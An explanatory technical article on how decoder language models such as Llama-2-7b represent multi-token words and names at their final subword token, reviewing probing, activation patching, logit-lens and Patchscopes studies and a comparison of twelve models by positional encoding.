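# Reading multi-token words and entities at their final subword token

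## Tokens, hidden states and the last piece of a word

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed list, and many tokens are only fragments of words. Most names and many rarer words occupy several tokens. To find out what a model represents about such a word, or about the person or place behind a name, researchers have to choose which token to examine. In the models behind current chatbots, they usually choose the last one because of how these models pass information along a sequence.

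### How a tokenizer splits text

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model runs. Developers usually fix its vocabulary before training with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that builds longer tokens by repeatedly merging pairs that often occur side by side. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into subwords based on frequency, without regard for meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern` (the underscore stands for a space), so neither "north" nor "east" remains intact. The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into `_Hawai` and `i`, but lower-case "hawaii" into `_ha`, `w`, `ai` and `i`. Both versions end in the token `i`, which on its own has almost no connection to Hawaii.

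A larger vocabulary means fewer splits. Llama-2-7b has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and its successor Llama-3-8b has about 128,000, so a word that takes three tokens in Llama-2-7b may take only one in Llama-3-8b.

Most tokenizers always split a given string the same way, although other splits would also spell it. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of "sampler", which a tokenizer might always split into `_sam` and `pler`, even though `_s`, `ample` and `r` spell the same word. Experimenters can give a model one of these other splits. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) feed a model "table" as `_ta` and `ble`, a split its tokenizer would not choose, and compare the result with what the model computes from the single token `_table`.

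### Hidden states, attention and MLPs

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The layers then update these vectors one layer at a time, and the vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, so the four tokens of "northeastern" produce 128 hidden states, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, from which a researcher could try to read the word.

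Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both add their output to the vector that is already there. In the form that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use, which leaves out normalisation and bias terms, the update is

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

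where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP.

Attention moves information between positions using several heads in parallel. For position $i$, each head computes a weight for every position it may draw on, with the weights summing to one, and takes the weighted sum of transformed copies of the hidden states at those positions. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Information from `ort` can therefore reach the vector at `astern` only through attention.

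Applying the update layer after layer gives a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_i^{k} + m_i^{k} \right)$$

The hidden state is the embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. The experiments are possible because a researcher can delete or replace one term of this sum and leave the rest alone. Because each layer only adds to the sum, it can remove information only by adding something that cancels it.

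### Why the final subword comes first

GPT and Llama are decoder models, which generate text from left to right. During training, such a model must predict each token using only the tokens before it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention weight from each position to every later position to zero.

The consequence for split words follows in a few lines. Let the tokens be $t_1, \dots, t_N$. The embedding $h_i^0$ depends on $t_i$ alone. Suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ the hidden state at every position $j$ depends only on $t_1, \dots, t_j$. Attention at position $i$ in the next layer mixes only positions $j \le i$, so its output depends on nothing beyond $t_1, \dots, t_i$, and the MLP brings in nothing from elsewhere. Therefore, at every layer,

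$$h_i^{\ell} = f_{\ell}(t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

A word that occupies positions $s$ to $e$ has its final subword at $e$, which is the first position where the model can have received the whole word.

The argument shows only that $e$ is the first position that can draw on the whole word. Every later position can draw on it too, and a model can sometimes predict the word at an earlier position. Feucht and colleagues note that "Space" could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so a model has little basis for adding facts about Seattle at that point, whereas `_The`, `_E` and `iff` may already be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

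The mask also prevents later text from changing a token's hidden state. Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, trained a classifier on the hidden states of the decoder GPT-2 XL to label names by type. It labelled "Harry Potter" as a person in "Harry Potter is a book title" but as a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter", because only the second sentence mentions the book before the name.

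Encoder models such as BERT, which are trained to fill in blanks in a finished sentence, have no causal mask. The hidden state at a blanked-out word combines the words on both sides, as *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes for one such model. So the first piece of "northeastern" can in principle hold as much about the word as the last. The derivation above gives no reason to prefer the final subword in an encoder, and the best position has to be found by measurement.

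### Probes, patching and the logit lens

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. It has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction (for a choice between classes, usually into probabilities). The property might be a word's part of speech or the country a city lies in. Researchers normally train a separate probe for each layer, then compare layers. High accuracy can reflect the probe's own capacity to memorise, so a careful study also trains one on random labels and reports the difference, which Barez and colleagues call selectivity.

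For yes-or-no properties, many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. When Busigin and Pinter shuffled the labels of their training data, AUROC fell from 0.94 or higher to between 0.49 and 0.52, as expected if the original probe had found a real pattern.

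Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one vector with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replacement vector carried information about the landmark that the model used. Repeating this across layers and positions maps where that information matters. The method does not detect components that identify the prompt as a question about a location, because it only tests information that differs between the two prompts.

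The logit lens needs no training or second prompt. It multiplies an intermediate hidden state by $W_U$, the matrix the model uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Early hidden states may not be in the format that $W_U$ expects, so a meaningless list proves little. The output also consists of single tokens, which makes multi-token words hard to identify. Barez and colleagues point out that if a lens of this type returns "photo", it could stand for "photoperiodism" or some other word.

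### Decodable, used, or found only there

"The model stores the word at its last token" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest reading is that the word is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state at that position. Even this claim needs care. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may rely on the word's identity instead, which is enough to predict the category because most words belong mostly to one. The obvious safeguard is to test the probe on words absent from its training data.

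A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information it finds, and a failed probe does not show that the model ignores it. The clearest counterexamples come from images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count shapes, then probed and patched the same positions. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the summary token, which the network uses to produce its answer, but patching that token changed the prediction only in the final layers. At the positions of the shapes themselves, patching in the middle layers flipped the count, although probes there recovered little of it. This was one small network on an artificial task, so the pattern may not carry over to names in text, but it is enough to rule out both inferences. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds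 a similar difference within a single representation, after breaking activations into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

The strongest claim, that the information is found only at the final subword, is the hardest to establish. In a decoder, the other possible locations are mostly later positions, any of which may hold a copy. Suppose the last token of "Space Needle" and the word after it both carry the fact that the tower is in Seattle, and either copy is enough for the right answer. Replacing one with a vector from another prompt then changes nothing, and a researcher who tests positions one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backups in real models and cite a case in which other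 components made up for about 70 per cent of the effect of a disabled one. If copying a vector from a clean run into a corrupted run restores the right answer, that shows the vector is sufficient, but not that it is the only one carrying the information. To show that, a study has to test the other positions too, and ideally disable several at once.

### Finding the final subword in a text

An error of one position in choosing the token means reading a comma or half a name. The dependable method is to use character positions. Many tokenizer libraries can return the range of characters each token covers in the original text. The researcher finds where the name ends in the string and takes the token that covers its last character.

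Simple methods for finding a name's last token tend to fail because of spaces. Most current tokenizers attach a space to the front of the token that follows it, so `_table` and `table` are different vocabulary entries, and a name tokenized on its own may not yield the tokens it has in mid-sentence. Searching the sentence for the standalone tokens, or using their count to find where the name ends, can therefore miss. Some libraries also include the space in the token's character range, in which case no token starts exactly where the name does. Finding the token that contains the name's last character avoids both problems.

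Punctuation can cause trouble at the end of a word. Feucht and colleagues split their Wikipedia text into words at white space, a method they call naive. By that rule "silences," includes its comma, and if the comma is a separate token, it becomes the last token of the word. Possessives raise the same problem, since the name in "Monk's" ends at the k but the string between spaces ends at the s. A study can read before or after the possessive ending, but it should do the same throughout. Occasionally one token covers both the end of a name and the mark that follows. The name then has no final subword of its own, and dropping the case is safer than guessing.

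Because the space is attached to the start of a word's first token, nothing marks the end of the word, as Oh and Schuler (2024) point out in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. After "I was a" and `_mat`, the next token may be `_in`, which leaves the word as "mat", or `ron`, which turns it into "matron". By the derivation above, the hidden state at `_mat` is identical in the two sentences. So at a final subword, a decoder has received the whole word, but its input does not always show that the word is complete.

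Names inside longer names raise the same difficulty. In "New York Times", the token `_York` ends the name of a city but falls in the middle of a newspaper's name. Popovič and Färber discuss "New York Film Festival", where the correct label at "York" is a place and only "Festival" makes it an event. Their classifier for name boundaries did better with input from the token after the name than from the name's last token. Given the correct boundaries, a probe on the last token alone classified entity types with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 96.38 per cent on one standard dataset and 93.45 per cent on another. These scores show that entity type can be decoded at the final subword, but not how well it could be decoded at other positions.

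Existing labels do not solve the problem, because many datasets mark only the outermost name or only certain types. *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a small detector that finds entity mentions from a model's early layers. Across 13 benchmarks, the detector recovered 92.6 per cent of the labelled mentions, but only 23.2 per cent of its proposals matched a label. On two of those benchmarks, a language model judged the proposals, with people checking its judgements, and accepted about 92 per cent. A researcher who treats every unlabelled token as "not the end of a name" will therefore often be wrong.

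Even at the right token, the mask guarantees only that the word's pieces are available. Busigin and Pinter give a case in which that was not enough. When they split "advanced" into `_ad` and `vanced`, Llama-2-7b predicted nearly the same next words as after the intact word, including "technology". When they split it into `_advance` and `d`, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the `d` had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Every letter of "advanced" was available at the final position in both cases. Experiments are needed to determine whether and how a model assembles the word there.

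## Recovering split words from their last token

### Neurons that fire at the end of a word

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, named this assembly "de-tokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*. Later papers drop the hyphen. They trained language models with a modified MLP whose neurons (the individual numbers it computes between its two matrices) were easier for people to interpret. In the early layers, they found many neurons that responded to words or compounds spanning several tokens. One fired on `ing` when the previous token was `Trend`, and so responded to "Trending" as a unit. Near the output, they found neurons with the opposite role. One fired on `st` and raised the probability that `rag` came next, a step towards writing "stragglers".

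Elhage and colleagues called this account very preliminary. They had judged neurons largely from the text that activated each one most strongly, and they later cautioned that such examples are a poor guide to how a neuron behaves on other text.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They searched the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to 21 two-word compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors". A neuron had to fire on the pair but not on either word next to other words. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much wider sample of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

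A model can still identify a phrase by combining such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security", though each also fires on a different set of other phrases. Because these sets differ, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. This method works well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at any given position, so the neurons never have to represent two at once. It also lets a layer represent far more phrases than it has neurons. A researcher looking for a word should therefore examine the whole hidden state rather than expect one neuron per word.

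### Words and shuffled nonwords

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) did this for the last token of split words. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7b and found similar trends in Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024.

They first tested whether the hidden state distinguishes a real word from a meaningless string. They took 10,000 words from the Project Gutenberg book collection, each two to four tokens long, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them. Each token kept a position it occupies in real words, so the `ing` of "directing" could end a nonword. Because the same endings occur in both groups, a probe given only the last token's identity should learn very little.

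The probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier. It stored the hidden states of 80 per cent of the strings, then labelled each remaining string according to the four stored states closest to its own. In the first layers, accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, where the probe reached only 61 per cent. This suggests that the model registers more than the fact that tokens such as `direct` and `ing` often occur side by side. In "unhappiness", which they give as `un`, `h` and `appiness`, `h` follows `un` as regularly as `appiness` follows `h`. If familiar neighbours were enough, the probe should have done about as well at `h` as at the last token.

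The control rules out an explanation based on familiar neighbours alone, but it does not establish what the probe detects. The last position has access to more of the string. The first two tokens of a shuffled nonword may well begin a real word, and only the third rules that out. A signal for how often the complete sequence appeared in training would produce the same jump from 61 to 89 per cent. The errors are also consistent with such a signal, since the real words that the probe misclassified were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", and misclassified nonwords such as "nonwith" tended to resemble real words. Either way, the signal is much stronger at the last token, so the uncertainty hardly matters for choosing a position.

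### Splitting words that the tokenizer keeps whole

A model can tell words from nonwords without identifying the word. To test whether it identifies the word, Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words and split them at random into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into `ca` and `ts`. The words came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the model also received the 100 tokens before each word. If the model reassembles the word, the hidden state at `ts` should come to resemble the vector for "cats".

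They measured the resemblance with a variant of the logit lens. Applied at `ts`, the usual lens, which relies on the output matrix $W_U$, would tend to return whatever the model expects after "cats". Kaplan and colleagues used the input embeddings instead, because these vectors represent the token that the model is reading. A word $w$ counts as retrieved at layer $\ell$ if

$$\arg\max_{v}\; E_v \cdot h_e^{\ell} = w$$

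where $E_v$ is the input embedding of vocabulary item $v$ and $h_e^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at the final subword. With about 32,000 candidates, a correct answer by luck is very unlikely. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, gave nearly identical curves.

In Llama-2-7b, retrieval was high from layer 8 and passed 80 per cent at layer 15. It then declined, possibly because the later layers turn the vector into a prediction of the next token. Overall, 93.2 per cent of the words were retrieved correctly from at least one layer. Removing the 100 tokens of context, which could have revealed the word, lowered the rates only slightly.

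Typing errors are a harder test. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a character in each word, for example changing "development" to "develpoment", which the tokenizer split into `de`, `vel`, `p` and `oment`. The last token matched the correctly spelled word about 40 per cent of the time at the best layers, and 66 per cent of the words matched in at least one layer. Joining the pieces cannot produce the correct word, so the model must also draw on what it has learned about which words exist.

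Results on unusual splits suggest the same conclusion. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4 per cent of their normal performance across 20 benchmarks when the input was split randomly, and up to 90.8 per cent when it was split into single characters.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also compared hidden states with input embeddings, using three models that read text as single characters. Under their looser rule, a token counted as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. At the best layer, 51 to 97 per cent of the original tokens met this rule, depending on the model and benchmark.

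They then tested whether the models use the words they recover. At the characters of each word, they removed the part of the hidden state along the word's output vector. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped substantially when the removal began in the early layers, but barely changed when it began later. This is better evidence of use than any lens can give. However, the recovery score is a poor guide to how well a model handles character input. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51 to 55 per cent of tokens and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy on character input, whereas Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56 to 71 per cent and lost 31 to 36 points.

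### Asking the model to repeat the word

Most names and rare words have no token of their own, so the embedding matrix has no row to compare them with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues turned to Patchscopes, a method in which a model puts one of its own hidden states into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe it as a form of activation patching in which the second prompt contains a placeholder and invites the model to describe or repeat whatever stands there. The researcher overwrites the hidden state at the placeholder with the state $h_i^{\ell}$ saved from a source text,

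$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}$$

and lets the model continue writing. The position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ belong to the second run, and the method needs no training.

To trace how a model builds up a name across layers, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, and had the model describe it. The model described a country in the United Kingdom from layers 1 and 2, a royal title from layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only from layer 6. The last token had therefore incorporated the nearest words of the name first. Across 400 entities, the descriptions matched Wikipedia far less well for obscure entities than for popular ones.

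The layers after the patch can add knowledge. For example, the model also mentioned Diana's humanitarian work, which it may have supplied during the second run. The vector was the model's only information from the source text, so a success shows that the vector was enough for the model to work out the answer, though the vector may not have contained all of it.

Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the input embedding of X with the hidden state of the split word's last token. They counted a success only if the model wrote the complete word. For "unhappiness", the model had to start with `un`, even though the hidden state came from the position of `appiness`. A success therefore means that information about the earlier tokens had reached the last one.

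Llama-2-7b did best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, repeating 64 per cent of the naturally split words. For 77.4 per cent of the words, a vector from at least one layer worked. The best layers come much earlier than layer 15, where retrieval of the artificial splits peaked. One plausible reason is that the second run can finish a partly assembled word, while the lens succeeds only once the word is already the closest match. The two tests also used different words, so the earlier peak does not show that the model assembles rare words faster.

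### Attention first, MLPs next

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the components that assemble split words. Using 5,571 words, they measured how strongly the last token of a two-token word attends to the first, and compared this with how strongly single-token words attend to the token before them. Attention was higher for the split words in layers 1 and 2 but lower from layer 3 to layer 17, falling by up to about 90 per cent from its early peak. Words of three and four tokens gave a similar pattern. This timing fits a model that collects the pieces early and then makes little use of them, although attention weights alone do not show what information moved.

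They applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the last token and checked whether it decoded to the whole word. It did for 85 per cent of words according to the paper's introduction, but the detailed results, which come from the words with typing errors, give 70 per cent. In both cases the word appeared in MLP outputs before it dominated the hidden state.

They then split words such as "eating" into a root and a suffix, found the layers whose MLP output decoded to the whole word, and set those outputs to zero. Retrieval fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

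Part of that fall follows from how they chose the layers. The hidden state is a sum, so, normalisation aside, the lens score for the word $w$ is a sum as well:

$$E_w \cdot h_e^{\ell} = E_w \cdot h_e^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(E_w \cdot a_e^{k} + E_w \cdot m_e^{k}\right)$$

An MLP output that decodes to "eating" has a large $E_w \cdot m_e^{k}$. Deleting it necessarily lowers the score for "eating", whereas deleting a random output removes no such term. The experiment is good evidence that a few MLPs write the word into the hidden state. It is weaker evidence that the model's later computation depends on them, because it measured the outcome with the lens itself.

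### What "inner lexicon" adds

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that the MLPs retrieve words from it. This is a stronger claim than that a word can be recovered from its last token, because it implies that the model has learned particular words as units and looks them up rather than computing them from their parts. They describe the lexicon as "soft", meaning that several vectors may combine to form a word and the same word may be stored in more than one layer.

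The typing errors are the best evidence that the model stores words, and the poor results for rare words are also consistent with this. The repeat test is more ambiguous because a model without a lexicon could repeat a string it had never seen by copying every earlier token to the last position. Running the same test on shuffled nonwords would help separate the two explanations. If the model repeated them as reliably as real words, copying would be enough to explain the results.

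There is less support for the idea that the model looks up one entry per word. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the repeat test to parts of words in newer models, chiefly Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2025. In their example, the name "Layla" is split into `L`, `ay` and `la`. The model could repeat "Lay" from the second token after one layer, but could repeat the full name from the last token only at the fifth layer. They found such intermediate prefixes in several languages and concluded that the lexicon does not simply separate words from non-words. Busigin and Pinter found that scaling an early MLP's output up or down changes the reconstruction smoothly, which they take to rule out discrete retrieval. The overlapping neurons found by Gurnee and colleagues are also consistent with a system in which many words share the same parts. "Lexicon" is a fair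 description of what the model has learned, but it is misleading if it suggests a separate entry for each word.

### Fused vectors as vocabulary items

If a single vector can stand for a whole word, it should also work as an input in ordinary text. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues added vectors for about 4,300 multi-token words to Llama-2-7b's embedding matrix as new vocabulary items, taking each vector from the first layer where the repeat test succeeded. They left the rest of the model unchanged and measured how often it still predicted the next token correctly among the tokens of its original vocabulary.

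The unmodified model was right 57.7 per cent of the time. Inserting the new vectors unchanged lowered accuracy to 53.5 per cent, slightly below the 54.5 per cent achieved by replacing each word with the plain embedding of its last token. Kaplan and colleagues then fitted a linear map from hidden states to input embeddings, using only words that already had their own token. When they passed the new vectors through this map before inserting them, accuracy rose to 56.7 per cent. This closed about two-thirds of the gap between using the plain last-token embedding and the unmodified model, so the vectors contributed something that the last token's embedding alone did not.

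Expanding the vocabulary is useful in practice because it shortens the input. In a larger trial with about 10,000 new words, it reduced the number of tokens in WikiText-103 by 10.5 per cent. Mehta and colleagues have since developed the approach for languages in other scripts. The failure of the untransformed vectors is just as useful for interpreting hidden states, because the model could repeat the words from those same vectors when asked but could not use them well in running text until the map changed their format.

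### Words that the repeat test does not recover

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6 per cent of words that were never recovered may be missing from the model's lexicon, which is probably true of some of them. When they looked for words to add to the vocabulary, the success rate was 72.9 per cent for WikiText-103, 58.3 per cent for the medical texts of PubMed, and 16.0 per cent for Arabic Wikipedia.

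But repetition can fail for other reasons. The test feeds a vector from the middle of the model into the first layers, which may be unable to process it even if it identifies the word. The model may also recover the word's meaning but misspell it, which counts as a failure. A trained probe avoids both problems, so it might still detect the word's part of speech, or whether the word names a city, when the model can't reproduce the word from the same vector.

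Reading the last token at one fixed layer is likely to recover fewer words than the 77.4 per cent figure suggests, because that figure counts a word as recovered if any layer succeeds. At the best layers, the figure was 64 per cent. A probe that fails on a set of rare medical terms may be failing because the model never assembled the words, not because it lacks the property being probed. A rough check is to run the repeat test on the same words and compare the probe's accuracy on the words the test recovers with its accuracy on the rest. Dropping the unrecovered words would raise the average accuracy, but it would also bias the sample towards common words, which were the easiest to read.

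## How attention and MLP layers combine the pieces of a word

Kaplan and colleagues found that deleting a few MLP outputs stops Llama-2-7b from assembling most split words. That leaves open what attention brings to the last token and what the MLP does with it. Busigin and Pinter designed an experiment to separate the two. They worked mainly on Llama-2-7b and split words that its tokenizer keeps whole. They number layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer.

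### Canonicity

To score how well the model has put a split word together, Busigin and Pinter run the word twice, once in pieces and once as a single token. They then compare the two hidden states near the end of the network:

$$c = \cos\left(h_e^{\,n-2}(\text{split}),\; h^{\,n-2}(\text{whole})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers, $e$ is the position of the final subword, and $c$ is called the split's canonicity. In Llama-2-7b, $c$ is read at layer 30, the second-to-last, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

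Similar vectors may not produce similar behaviour, so they also checked the model's predictions. The split word and the intact word led to the same top prediction 78 per cent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24 per cent of the time in the lowest fifth. The two splits of "advanced", `_ad` `vanced` and `_advance` `d`, are one example of this difference. The splits of "shown" are another. `_sh` `own` scores 0.96, while `_show` `n` scores 0.29, and the model's top continuation of the second split turns the `n` into "nights".

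A model can still identify a word when canonicity is low. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words with unusual splits and correct any typos, and both the base and instruction-tuned versions succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet neither version could tell an unusual split from a real misspelling at better than chance. Canonicity is a stricter test than identification because it measures whether the model treats a split word like the intact one. A model may therefore identify a word on request and still continue the text oddly.

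### Pairs of words that share a token

Busigin and Pinter's main idea was to compare words that differ in only one of their two tokens. Llama-2-7b reconstructs "poor" well from `_po` and `or` (canonicity 0.91) but "error" badly from `_err` and `or` (0.48). Both words end in the same token, so the last position starts from the same embedding, and any difference there must come through attention. "Folder" and "food" share their first token instead. The model reconstructs "folder" well from `_fo` and `lder` (0.94) but "food" badly from `_fo` and `od` (0.51), although attention draws on the same first token in both. They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each kind, each with one word the model reconstructs well and one it reconstructs badly.

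They then patched one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how far the failed run's final state moved towards the successful word. For "poor" and "error", the question is whether a run on "error" ends up looking like "poor". With every similarity measured against the single token `_poor`, the score is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

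When the first token differs, patching the attention output of layer 1 closes 53 per cent of the gap. Patching any component before layer 1 has no effect, and patching any single MLP closes no more than 28 per cent. With the layer 1 attention patch, the model's top prediction matches its top prediction for the successful word 27.6 per cent of the time, up from 3.5 per cent. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word raises the figure only to 3.9 per cent.

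Attention also moves information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter tested whether the effect was specific to split words by running the same patch on phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for these phrases, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words.

When the first token is the same, patching layer 1 attention closes only 1 per cent of the gap. The design makes this almost inevitable, because the two attention outputs are already nearly identical (average cosine similarity 0.95). This similarity suggests that attention's output depends mostly on the first token. If it carried a general signal that assembly was going well, it would differ between "folder" and "food".

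In these pairs, patching the layer 1 MLP output closes 53 per cent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers information about the first token and the MLP combines it with the last one. The evidence for the MLP's role is less clear, because the output copied from "folder" may represent the whole word, or it may mainly describe `lder` and leave later layers to join that to `_fo`. Patching in the output of an unrelated word closes 12 per cent of the gap, but that word also lacks `lder`. Using a different word that ends in `lder` would help distinguish the two explanations.

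### A weak signal from a few heads

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the 32 heads in layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closes 17 per cent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7 per cent. Patching all three closes 39 per cent, more than the sum of the separate effects.

The content these heads copy from the first token (their value vectors) matters far more than where they attend, since swapping the attention weights between runs has a negligible effect. This helps to interpret the rise in attention that Kaplan and colleagues measured in the early layers. The attention weights direct the last token of a split word to the tokens before it, but the value vectors carry the word's identity.

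The three heads write vectors that align only weakly with the embedding of the whole word. Their average cosine similarity with it is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This is above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Still, the heads' combined contribution in that direction correlates with success at 0.52. A lens applied to the attention output would probably not reveal the word, even though this output has more influence than any other component on which word the model assembles.

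Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found similar heads by another method. These "subword merging heads" carry information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones. They are among the most important heads in the lower layers, but they matter little for tokens that do not continue a word.

### Longer words and relay positions

Busigin and Pinter extended the test to words in up to six pieces. For example, "anticipation" (`_ant`, `ic`, `ipa`, `tion`) and "participation" (`_part`, `ic`, `ipa`, `tion`) differ only in the first piece. They patched the entire hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where this closed 80 per cent of the gap.

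Two-token words reached the threshold at layer 2 and six-token words at layer 6. The third token added about three layers, and each later token added less than one. The distance from the differing token to the final token also mattered, since three-token words reached the threshold at layer 5 when they differed in the first token but at layer 3 when they differed in the middle one.

The extra layers suggest that information sometimes travels from the first piece to the last through intermediate positions. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took successful runs and replaced the state at a middle position, such as `ic`, with the state from the failed run. The token there is the same in both words, so the replacement can only remove what the position has picked up from earlier in the word. Canonicity at the last position fell, which means that the last position had been getting first-token information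 from the middle of the word.

Each middle position relays information over two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9 per cent in three-token words and 21 per cent in five-token words. In five-token words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the positions partly compensate for one another. Testing one position at a time understates what the middle of a word contributes. Most of the canonicity still remains when every middle position at a given layer is replaced, presumably because the last position also reads the first piece directly.

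Yang and colleagues observed the same early dependence with a much more extreme split, into single characters. They blocked attention among the characters of each original token. Blocking it from an early layer onwards substantially lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, whereas blocking it only from a later layer lowered it much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers also reduced the number of words that could be read from the hidden states. This result does not rely on canonicity, so it is independent support for the early dependence.

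### Positional encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention first moved information from a word's earlier tokens to its final token, and the MLPs combined it there at about the same depth or slightly later. The number of layers this took varied widely between models, and the differences correlated with how each model represents word order.

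Older models such as GPT-2 learn a vector for each absolute position (first, second and so on) and add it to the token's embedding. Before attention compares two tokens' vectors, rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the comparison reflects the distance between the tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from the attention score. The table gives the layer at which the last position reached the 80 per cent threshold.

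| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7b | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
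| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The RoPE models all finish early. No other property that Busigin and Pinter compared, including size, training data and tokenizer, divides the models in the same way. But the twelve models differ in many respects at once, so a firm causal claim would need two models trained identically except for positional encoding.

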